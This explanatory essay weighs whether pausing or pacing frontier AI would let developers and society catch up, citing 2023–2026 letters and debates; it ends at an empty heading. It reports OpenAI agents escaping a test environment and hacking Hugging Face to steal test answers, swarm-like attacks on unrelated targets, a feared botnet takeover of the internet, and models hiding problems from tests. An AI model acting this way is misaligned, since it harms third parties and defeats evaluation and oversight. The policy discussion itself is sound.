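# Would a pause on AI development give developers and society time to catch up and adapt?

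## What a pause would stop, and who would be catching up

A pause on AI development would stop part of the work of building more capable AI, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Proposals for a pause concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build these, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters say a pause would give engineers time to make these systems safe and everyone else time to adjust to them. Opponents reply that AI advances too fast for anyone to catch up, that lawmakers and regulators always act too late, or that people adapt to a technology only by using it. In 2026 much of the argument has turned to a milder measure, a slowdown, which supporters call "pacing" and in which development continues at a deliberately reduced rate.

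### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, while policymakers built up the means to oversee AI. Everyone else would enjoy a long "AI summer" with existing systems, which would "give society a chance to adapt".

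Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but they hoped the pause would at least build the political will for it. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, governments took more interest in AI afterwards, but the companies kept accelerating. In 2025 a Future of Life Institute statement called instead for an open-ended ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". More than 134,000 people have signed it.

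Employees of the leading AI laboratories published the next letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. Earlier that month OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. The employees wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks", to develop security measures and to strengthen oversight. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the speed of automated AI development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) and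 stressed that the signatories were asking for preparation, not yet for a change of speed. There were 1,224 signatories at first, and Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but on one rough count they made up only about a tenth of Anthropic's staff and 2 to 3 percent of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feared that AI's growing part in building its own successors would outrun safety work. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him within nine hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote. David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that slowing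 down lets adversaries catch up, and dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

None of this amounted to support for a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, wants the companies to stop outright.

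### What would stop and what would go on

Developers build a model in stages, and a pause could stop any of them. The first and usually largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data. In later training, developers reward the model for following instructions, solving problems and carrying out long tasks. Meanwhile, researchers look for better methods, and their work leads to algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same computing power. Once a model works, the company's own staff use it, often to write code and run experiments for the next model, before the company releases it to the public.

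The 2023 signatories wanted to pause training. Nobody can measure the power of a model that does not exist yet, so the Future of Life Institute suggested stopping training runs whose total computation exceeded some threshold. Anthropic has since taken a narrower step. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks but kept selling its current models.

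A stop to pretraining leaves a good deal running. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), observed that the newest capabilities came mostly from scaling up later training on older computing clusters. If he is right, a company could hold off pretraining for months and still make its existing models markedly better. Research on methods is harder to stop, since it can go on without a giant training run. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, counts the difficulty of verifying limits on such research among the reasons why a stop lasting decades would probably not hold. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.)

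Stopping only the public release of a model has the opposite gap, because it does not by itself prevent the developer from using the model to build another. For example, Nolan reports that in 2026 US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Internal use is already substantial at Anthropic, which published research in June 2026 showing that its Claude models wrote the large majority of the code that went into its codebase.

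Under nearly every proposal, people would keep using models already on the market. The Future of Life Institute said so explicitly in 2023. Firms would keep finding uses for these models, students would keep doing homework with them, and criminals would keep misusing them, so a pause would hardly feel like a standstill to anyone outside the laboratories. Better models would stop arriving, or at least arrive less often. This would affect what researchers call the capability overhang, the gap between what existing models can do and what people and firms have learned to do with them. That gap could only shrink during a full pause, but it might well keep growing if only pretraining stopped.

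### How long, and until what

Supporters and critics of a pause held a written debate in 2023 but could not agree on what "pause" meant. *Pause For Thought*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, sorted their positions into categories that are still useful.

Alexander's "simple pause" is the one proposed in the 2023 letter, in which everyone stops for six months, or some other fixed time, and then resumes. Many participants had signed that letter, yet the organisers found nobody to argue for a simple pause. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause might not slow them down. Chips would also keep improving, and developers could use the better chips all at once when the pause ended. The worry, known as compute overhang, is that capability would then jump instead of progressing gradually. Alexander granted one real benefit,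 more time for alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend) and for social and political preparation, but he thought this kind of pause made poor use of that time.

A "surgical pause" would come just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study. It would last as long as the lead over less careful rivals allows. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for slightly less than two years. But perhaps nobody will know when AI is about to become dangerous, or how big the lead is.

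A "regulatory pause" stops development until the preparations are complete, for example until a government has set up an agency that examines frontier models much as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Alexander worried that such an agency might approve almost nothing, although he added that people who fear a catastrophe may accept that outcome. His list ranges from a total stop to no pause at all.

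A pause of fixed length ends on its date whether or not anyone is ready, while a conditional pause lasts until somebody judges that people are ready, so it needs a test of readiness and a judge whom the parties trust. Conditions can also start a pause. In a survey of 51 experts cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all made promises of this sort, and Sanders quoted those promises to the companies in the August 2026 letter that Mowshowitz reprints. Amodei rejects a pause, but his proposal for pacing also includes such a condition. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his proposal for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have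 improved to match.

How slow a slowdown would be is far from settled. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate", according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. That rate is slow only compared with the one he expects otherwise, once AI models do most of the research. A legislature or school that cannot keep up now would fall behind faster under Ball's version than it does today.

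A waiting period, a fixed time during which a new model may not be used to build more capable ones, is smaller still. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has introduced one of 14 days. It restricts only one use of the model, though perhaps the one that most affects the speed of later AI development.

### Who is behind, and what catching up would mean

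The letters focus most on the people who do safety work at the developers. These people would have caught up when a developer could show, before deploying a model, that it will do what its makers intend. The 2023 signatories set the standard at "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed the 2026 letter said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Drake Thomas of Anthropic listed what he would use slower development for, including better tools for understanding what goes on inside a model, experienced outside auditors, stronger means of control and close study of individual incidents.

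Cyber defenders, the people who secure software and networks, have a more definite goal, which is to find and fix the flaws a new model can exploit before attackers have a model as good. The time they have to do this is the adaptation buffer, the interval between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Hammond thought this buffer was already too short for Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, because other developers would soon release something similar for anyone to download.

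For lawmakers and regulators, the usual complaint is regulatory lag, the delay between a technical change and the rules that deal with it. (Legal scholars call it the pacing problem, which is unrelated to "pacing" as a policy.) Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a day to say hello. He points out that within four years AI models went from hardly producing one sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Passing a law is only part of catching up. The 2023 signatories also wanted capable regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, auditing, liability for harm and public money for safety research. In a September 2026 letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three of the strongest US state laws on frontier AI urged the laboratories to pace development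 together, so they evidently do not think their laws are enough.

Workplaces and schools get the least attention. The 2023 signatories asked for "well-resourced institutions" to cope with economic and political disruption but did not say what these institutions would do. The 2026 signatories mentioned "society at large", but the only uses they named for the time were work on risks, security and oversight. A country might reasonably be said to have caught up when firms know which tasks to give to AI and have trained their staff accordingly, people who lose their jobs can find others, and schools have decided what pupils still need to learn and can examine them on it fairly. No one can say exactly when a country has reached that point, so it is a poor condition for ending a pause.

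All four parties have some work they can finish and some they must keep doing. Fixing a known software flaw or passing a law is a one-off task. Testing for dangerous behaviour has to be repeated for each new model, and the tests themselves become outdated. Hammond noted that METR, an organisation that measures how long AI models can work on their own, could no longer measure beyond 13 hours. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter wrote that "alignment isn't an issue you solve once".

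A single pause helps much less with ongoing tasks. Suppose testers need three months for each new model and a new model arrives every two months. Their backlog grows by one month of work every two months. A six-month pause lets them clear six months of work, but a year after it ends the backlog is as large as it was before the pause. If a new model came only every three months, the backlog would stop growing for good. Carlsmith similarly argues that restraint should apply afresh at each new level of capability, with standards that a developer can actually meet, and that picturing one pause in which researchers solve the problem is misleading.

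Some tasks involve both one-time and ongoing work. A legislature passes a law once, but somebody has to keep its definitions current. "More powerful than GPT-4" described the frontier in March 2023, but by 2026 it also covered models far behind the frontier.

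## The case that a pause would buy useful time

People who want to slow down or stop frontier AI disagree about a lot, but they share some views about why more time would help. They argue that protective work is behind and that money alone will not let it catch up. They also argue that today's models are good enough to learn from, that people could keep using them during a pause, and that the public has hardly begun to decide what it wants from the technology. A person could accept any one of these claims and doubt the rest.

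### Work that money cannot hurry

The core of the argument, in Carlsmith's words, is that "safety progress takes time." At each stage of development, someone has to make sure that the next stage's systems will stay under control, and this work fails if those systems arrive before it is done. Carlsmith says safe development depends on three abilities: making new levels of capability safe, judging how risky a given step would be, and holding back when the risk is too high. Developers can choose to hold back, but they can't schedule the scientific insights that safety work needs.

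Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early version of this case in a 2023 post arguing that the world was not ready. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. He saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and thought that if it did, nobody could realistically put enough protection in place. He wrote that information security might take years to build up, and that alignment needed breakthroughs on which "we can't put a timeline", so even decades of hard work might or might not be enough. Spending more may speed up security work, but it can't guarantee a breakthrough in alignment.

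A pause could still help if AI models soon do the safety research themselves, much faster than people. Carlsmith hopes they will, since he considers human researchers "too scarce and slow", but he argues that it still matters how much time the AI researchers get. Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose AI makes safety research five times as productive but also brings each new generation of models five times sooner. The amount of safety work done per generation then stays the same. Slowing the arrival of new models raises that amount, provided the safety researchers keep their tools. A rule that also kept them from using the newest models would reduce the gain.

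### Models worth studying

Amodei supports a slowdown now because researchers have models they can learn from, but he thinks the 2023 proposal "made little sense". The question then, he writes, was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models in 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so looking for such dangers in them was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes that if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent the time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

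Two developments changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors, which he says has drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer of 2026. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents alarmed him by acting as a swarm, attacking targets unrelated to their task and in some cases sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

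Karnofsky came to the opposite conclusion about the models of 2023. He thought people could already "learn a huge amount" from them about alignment and other things. He and Amodei agree that a pause is worth more when there is something to study, but they disagree about when that became true. Next year's models will always be more instructive than this year's, so anyone who waits for better models to study could put off slowing down forever. Amodei fairly answers that models now show the failures researchers want to prevent, so researchers needn't wait for later ones. His criticism of the 2023 letter is less convincing because it concerns only alignment research. The signatories also wanted time for policymakers and the public to prepare, and a parliament can set up a regulator without a deceptive model to study.

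It is unclear whether a year or two of research would be enough to solve alignment. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This is compatible with Amodei's essay, in which he does not promise that two years would solve the problem.

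### What people would give up

In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026), a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, asks everyone building frontier AI to stop work on self-improving AI and general superintelligence. He thinks the world would lose less than people suppose, because the benefits of today's models "are only just beginning to be deployed". He favours spreading those benefits and continuing to build specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He concedes that stopping may cause short-term economic pain.

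Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US make a similar point in an essay. They say a pause means no new frontier models, but plenty of research, learning and innovation. They compare AI to aircraft, where a newer model isn't progress if its door falls off in mid-air.

Existing benefits would continue during a pause, and the capability overhang suggests that many of them are still unused. But a pause could delay future benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, a two-year delay could mean two more years of deaths from those diseases. Specialised models might still find some of the cures during a pause. Nobody knows how many, since that depends on whether finding them requires solving narrow prediction problems of the kind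 AlphaFold handles or something closer to a general scientist.

Carlsmith accepts that people alive today would lose out from a delay, but he still thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back quite a lot as AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Waiting a year or two for a cure is worthwhile to someone who puts the chance of human extinction at several percent or more, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see only the deaths during the delay. Being able to keep using chatbots during a pause doesn't settle this disagreement.

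### Time for the public to decide

Supporters also want to give people outside the laboratories more time. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public deliberation is "surely a good thing". This is nearly all of Sanders's case in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026). He writes that humanity's future cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and that people in America and throughout the world must determine it. Elmore and De Simone add that even a perfect technical solution to alignment would leave open whose values the AI should serve. They describe a future in which people hand one decision after another to a well-meaning superintelligence, until humanity lives on as a kind of domesticated species.

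This is a good reason to want public deliberation, but a weaker reason to think a pause would bring it about. Anthropic, as quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, said that a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the "wider deliberative process" now missing. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning seems sound. Most of it also applies to a pause by every company, because somebody would still have to hold the hearings, put the question to voters and act on the answer.

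The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks involving the public in AI is not very dangerous. Some people who worry about AI would rather keep the public out of it, and she complains that they treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that one might awaken with unpredictable results. Carlsmith is more cautious and mentions that badly designed restraint could polarise people without making anyone safer.

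### From fourteen days to for ever

Supporters want very different amounts of time because they want it for different things. Amodei wants a year or two, which would come from slower development. He gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. The third is a technical judgment that he could revise, and he says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

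Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, which enraged the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls comparing Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop the car. After hearing about the 14 days, Häggström wished he had written 85 instead of 50. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days. Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and wants legislators to start with 60 to 90 days.

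Paul Christiano proposes a pause with a narrower purpose. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he speaks here for himself. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarises the proposal as a pause in algorithmic progress until the laboratories can secure their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Christiano sees roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and he puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

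He argues that a pause now, spent on security, would make it possible to slow down later. A laboratory might build a very powerful system, see signs that something is wrong and want to hold it back. If a foreign government has already stolen the weights or the methods, it can carry on without the laboratory, which would make it very hard for the laboratory to wait. With today's security, even careful people may be unable to slow down at the most dangerous moment.

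Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, would have the pause last until "our security and alignment are ready". Adding alignment broadens the proposal considerably, because there is no agreed standard for when alignment is ready, whereas engineers know roughly what good security looks like, even if the best attackers remain hard to stop. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

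*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for laboratories to adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to compress the information in text. Rather than pause for a set time, each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss takes no account of later training, so a limit based on loss alone would leave that training unrestricted, as would a stop to pretraining.

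The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a much longer slowdown is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the group that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. Its members do not believe that developers are a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI models speeding up the safety research. America's lead over China is far shorter than the time they think necessary. They would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing.

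In 2023 Karnofsky had imagined an even longer pause. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would stop improving general AI and stop work on the chips and methods that make improvement possible. It would resume when people knew how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again. He found it plausible that this cycle should last "decades or more". He was much less sure about partial versions. He thought an American moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if it didn't cover work on chips and methods. He thought the same moratorium would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next president would probably cancel.

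Sanders's legislation would immediately pause advanced AI development for an unstated period and permanently ban superintelligence. The ban would not buy time, because no amount of preparation would lift it. It would alarm people who fear that any stop might become permanent. Grace considers that risk low, writing that if the technology is so wonderful, people are "probably not going to forget about it".

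These people could all say "we need more time" and mean quite different things by it. If the laboratories paused for nine months and made their weights impossible for foreign spies to steal, Christiano would have been right about what a pause can do, but nobody would have learned whether two years is enough for alignment or ten for an international settlement. Likewise, if Congress spent a year-long pause arguing and passed nothing, that would count against hopes for better laws but not against the case for securing the laboratories.

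A one-year pause may be useful even if safety work needs many years. Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, and Lifland calls waiting periods helpful, though he wants longer ones. Their view depends on each additional month of work lowering the risk a little. If only a complete solution would make AI safe, a developer whose pause ended a year too early would be hardly better off than if it had never slowed down.

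### What supporters would do with the time

The question Amodei asked about 2023 applies equally to the 2026 proposals, and critics still ask, "Pause to do what?" A year-long pause with no planned work only delays the danger. Most supporters do list work to be done during a pause, though some are much more specific than others.

Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, goes through the four tasks in Amodei's first essay. One, which Amodei calls operational excellence, covers monitoring, keeping models inside sealed test environments, and cleaning up faulty training data and exercises. The other three are training models to behave better, understanding what happens inside them, and widening the range of tests. Amodei wants more varied tests because more capable models get better at appearing well behaved while hiding real problems.

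Ball, who writes about technical documentation, objects that all four produce knowledge that "stays inside the building". None of them gives ordinary users anything to read before they decide whether to trust an answer. Her own example supports a narrower complaint, because Anthropic had published research on a deliberately misaligned model that tried to get round the company's safeguards, and outside researchers could learn from it. But she found no mention of such behaviour in the security instructions for the company's coding product. Developers could still finish everything on Amodei's list and leave the people who use their products no better prepared.

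A company could assign more engineers now to improve its monitoring and seal its test environments better, without waiting for a slowdown. But it would then have fewer people working on its next product, and its competitors would gain on it. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Elmore and De Simone also want AI built free from market pressure. Some of what supporters call time is therefore relief from competition. Calendar time itself matters more for alignment and the study of what goes on inside models, where researchers don't yet know what they will find.

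Christiano's list is the shortest and the easiest to check. A laboratory could test its security by hiring skilled attackers to try to steal its model weights. He also told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong, or to respond properly. It would be much harder to confirm that these had matured enough. Ralston would use the time to pursue a verifiable international agreement and to work out "whether and under what conditions" anyone can safely go on to more general AI.

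Elmore and De Simone have by far the most ambitious list of what should happen before anyone considers building superintelligence. They consider a solution to alignment necessary but not sufficient. They suggest that national and global institutions might also need guardrails that people have strong reason to trust. Governments might need plans for global job loss and for keeping humans in charge of law and politics, and somebody would have to ensure that neither private companies nor single nations control the technology. They also want broad consent, for example through a global referendum, and a cultural shift toward caring more about future generations. A government could write a plan for job loss within a year or two, but no one has ever held a global referendum, and no one could say when a culture had shifted far enough. The world might never meet conditions like these, which does not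 seem to trouble Elmore and De Simone, who count an indefinite pause among the options humanity should weigh.

Sanders sets no tasks for the companies or the public to complete. Unlike his permanent ban on superintelligence, his pause needs such tasks, because without them nobody could tell when it should end.

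## The case that AI moves too fast for anyone to catch up

Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released a new model called Astra, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). By November OpenAI had a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a bill seldom becomes law in two months. Critics who think AI moves too fast think all catch-up work falls behind in the same way. Researchers learn how to control one generation of models, and then the next generation behaves differently. Legislators write rules for the systems they know about, and then developers build something the rules don't describe. On this view, a pause would let everyone finish their work on models that are about to become obsolete. They would have to start again when development resumed, and the pause would only have delayed the danger.

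For some work, it is quite plausible that AI moves too fast for anyone to catch up. Researchers might spend a year-long pause perfecting a way to catch a model lying by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If the next model can solve hard problems without writing anything out, most of that year's work will no longer be useful.

### Who argues from speed

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind refused to sign the 2023 letter. "I didn't sign because a six-month moratorium doesn't help," he told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, in a passage quoted in *williamkiely's shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Hassabis doubted that the whole world, including China, would stop, or that anyone could check whether it had. He also thought a pause might make things worse through compute overhang. After a ten-year moratorium, he said, a programming prodigy in a garage would have a home computer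 as powerful as a data centre, and "you'd be beholden to random actors".

Amodei has complained that in 2023 researchers had no models worth studying. If the models were that primitive, lessons from them would likewise have been of little use later.

Some people who fear AI more than Hassabis does also thought six months would achieve little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, refused to sign because he wanted governments to ban frontier development outright. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, a contribution to the 2023 debate, calls a temporary moratorium "an obviously good idea" that "doesn't go far enough, on its own" to improve humanity's chances much. So people who think a short pause is nearly useless against such a fast technology may still want one, or want a much longer one.

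The speed of AI persuades some people that a pause is useless and others that it is urgent. By September 2026 Hassabis and Amodei both supported a slowdown, Amodei partly because AI had sped up. Sanders reasons in the same way. Gambino reports in *'Slow this thing down'* that Sanders told a Stanford University audience that Congress and the public have "not a clue" about the scale and speed of what is coming, and called for policies to slow it down.

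### How fast models have improved

AI has moved fast. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced a test of reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments in *ARC-AGI-3*. People could solve every environment, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the test with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

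When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models.

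A third result bears more directly on how fast AI might improve itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so the comparison measured how well the model and the experts chose experiments and drew conclusions from them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with its experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each problem. AI models' efficiency at this has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. But choosing and interpreting experiments is only one part of AI research, so AI as a whole may be improving much more slowly.

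The first two results strengthen the case that tests go out of date. A regulator who had adopted ARC-AGI-3 as a warning sign in March would have needed a replacement by the end of the year. But these results measure capability, and a jump in capability doesn't by itself make a safety finding false or undo a precaution. For example, the lock on a server room works just as well after the models inside get better at mathematics. Critics would need evidence about catch-up work itself to show that it goes out of date as fast as benchmarks do.

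### "Pause to do what?"

Patel made the best-known challenge of 2026 to calls for a pause, even though he expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). Sanders had quoted Patel's description of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face when calling for a pause, and Patel replied on X that he disagreed with the conclusion. He wrote that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He granted that a pause might be important at some point, but said "you should have a clear story for why you're pausing" and asked what the pause would be used to do.

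Patel said he would support a pause to make sure that the AIs about to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, are "well monitored, robustly aligned, and capable enough to align their successors". But he warned that a worldwide pause would be hard to sustain while computing power kept building up.

His question was fair to ask of Sanders, whose proposed pause has no stated length or restart conditions. The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* (2026) also points this out. Other supporters have an answer, such as Christiano's plan to secure the laboratories first.

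Patel thought September was too early, perhaps because AIs must first be capable enough to align their successors. If today's models can't yet do that work, a pause now would leave all of it to human researchers. If models can do it in a year, a pause then would give safety researchers far more help. This is a reason to prefer what Alexander called a surgical pause, but AI moves so fast that someone waiting for the last safe moment might easily miss it. Models went from nearly the bottom of ARC-AGI-3 to the top in eight months.

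Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also thinks it is too early to pause. He talks with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A public that doesn't see the danger would probably waste much of a pause. But the case for waiting to pause is weaker if AI progress is about to speed up sharply, because people might then understand what is at stake only when they have a few months left to act.

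### What else would have to be true

Suppose developers are 24 months from building a model that could do catastrophic harm, and they stop for 12 months. If they then resume at their old speed, they will finish the model 36 months from now. The pause gives safety researchers 36 months to prepare instead of 24, even though, as the critics say, it only moves the problem to a later date.

Faster progress makes the same pause more valuable by this measure. If the dangerous model were only 6 months away, a 12-month pause would give researchers 18 months, three times as long as they would have without it. A pause changes the speed of AI development, so fast progress alone doesn't mean that a pause is useless.

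A critic therefore needs a further argument. A pause might not actually slow progress, because development would continue in some other form. Developers might also catch up to where they would have been as soon as the pause ended. Or the work done during the pause might not last. Each possibility would undermine the calculation above in a different way and threaten different kinds of work.

### If progress continues anyway

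A pause that stopped only the largest training runs would leave developers free to improve their models by other means. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored almost 30 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the setup around it changed. If such improvements, along with later training and research on methods, kept progress going at half its usual speed, a 12-month pause would delay the dangerous model by only 6 months.

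If models kept improving during a pause, the people most affected would be those whose work depends on what the models can do. Cyber defenders would still face steadily better tools for finding flaws, and testers would still have new behaviour to examine. Teachers might find that the product they had built their lessons around had changed again. A law that sets up a regulator would be less affected, since it doesn't depend on what models can currently do.

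Supporters can reply by making the pause broader. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes how a single company might do this. The company would stop all its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller capability research projects, and move its staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if others didn't follow its example. Because the company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, it could stop research that an outside inspector might never find. Moving staff would also increase the amount of safety work done each month, so even a short pause would bring some benefit. But the plan works only if the company is sincere, because one that wanted to cheat could label almost any capability research as product work.

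Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, writes that Amodei also worries that companies could game limits on training compute, or on the use of AI to build AI, more easily than rules based on what a model can do. If so, a poorly drafted pause might slow AI much less than its supporters hope. Critics could fairly raise this against particular proposals, but not against a pause that did stop the research.

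### If progress rebounds

Suppose developers in the 24-month example work twice as fast after the 12-month pause. The dangerous model then arrives in month 24, as it would have without a pause. Safety researchers gain no time, and they have to deal with two years of progress in one year.

A rebound would most harm work that proceeds step by step, such as studying each generation of models before developers build the next. Researchers can't study models that don't exist yet, so a year's pause followed by a year of rushed development is worse for them than two ordinary years. A rebound would do less harm to work that people finish during the pause. For example, a laboratory that has learned to protect its models from theft could still do so during the rush, though it would face more capable attackers.

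Hassabis was worried about newcomers as well as speed. In 2023 he was somewhat hopeful because "there are only a few leading actors, and we all know each other". If cheap computing power let thousands of people build frontier models after a moratorium, agreements among those few companies would achieve little. This is a serious objection to a ten-year pause, but a much weaker one to the six months that the signatories wanted, because home computers improve only slightly in that time. Hassabis also assumed that everything except AI would carry on as normal for ten years, but he didn't discuss what safety researchers and governments might achieve.

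One opponent of a pause, wolajacy (2026), expects AI progress to stay slow afterward rather than rebound. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* argues that progress in the short run depends on rapidly growing investment, which depends on market sentiment. A pause would break the momentum, and investors would be slow to return. It "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest, in which only the gradual improvement of chips would drive progress. wolajacy would consider this a disaster, because never building superintelligence seems worse to them than a moderate risk of extinction. But if the prediction is right, even a short pause would give people who want more time far more of it than planned.

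Hassabis and wolajacy can't both be right about the same pause. Hassabis expects data centres to keep improving, but they are expensive, and investors who had lost faith in AI would stop paying for them. Critics who say that a pause would achieve nothing because AI would race ahead afterwards should not also say that it would kill the technology.

### How long the work lasts

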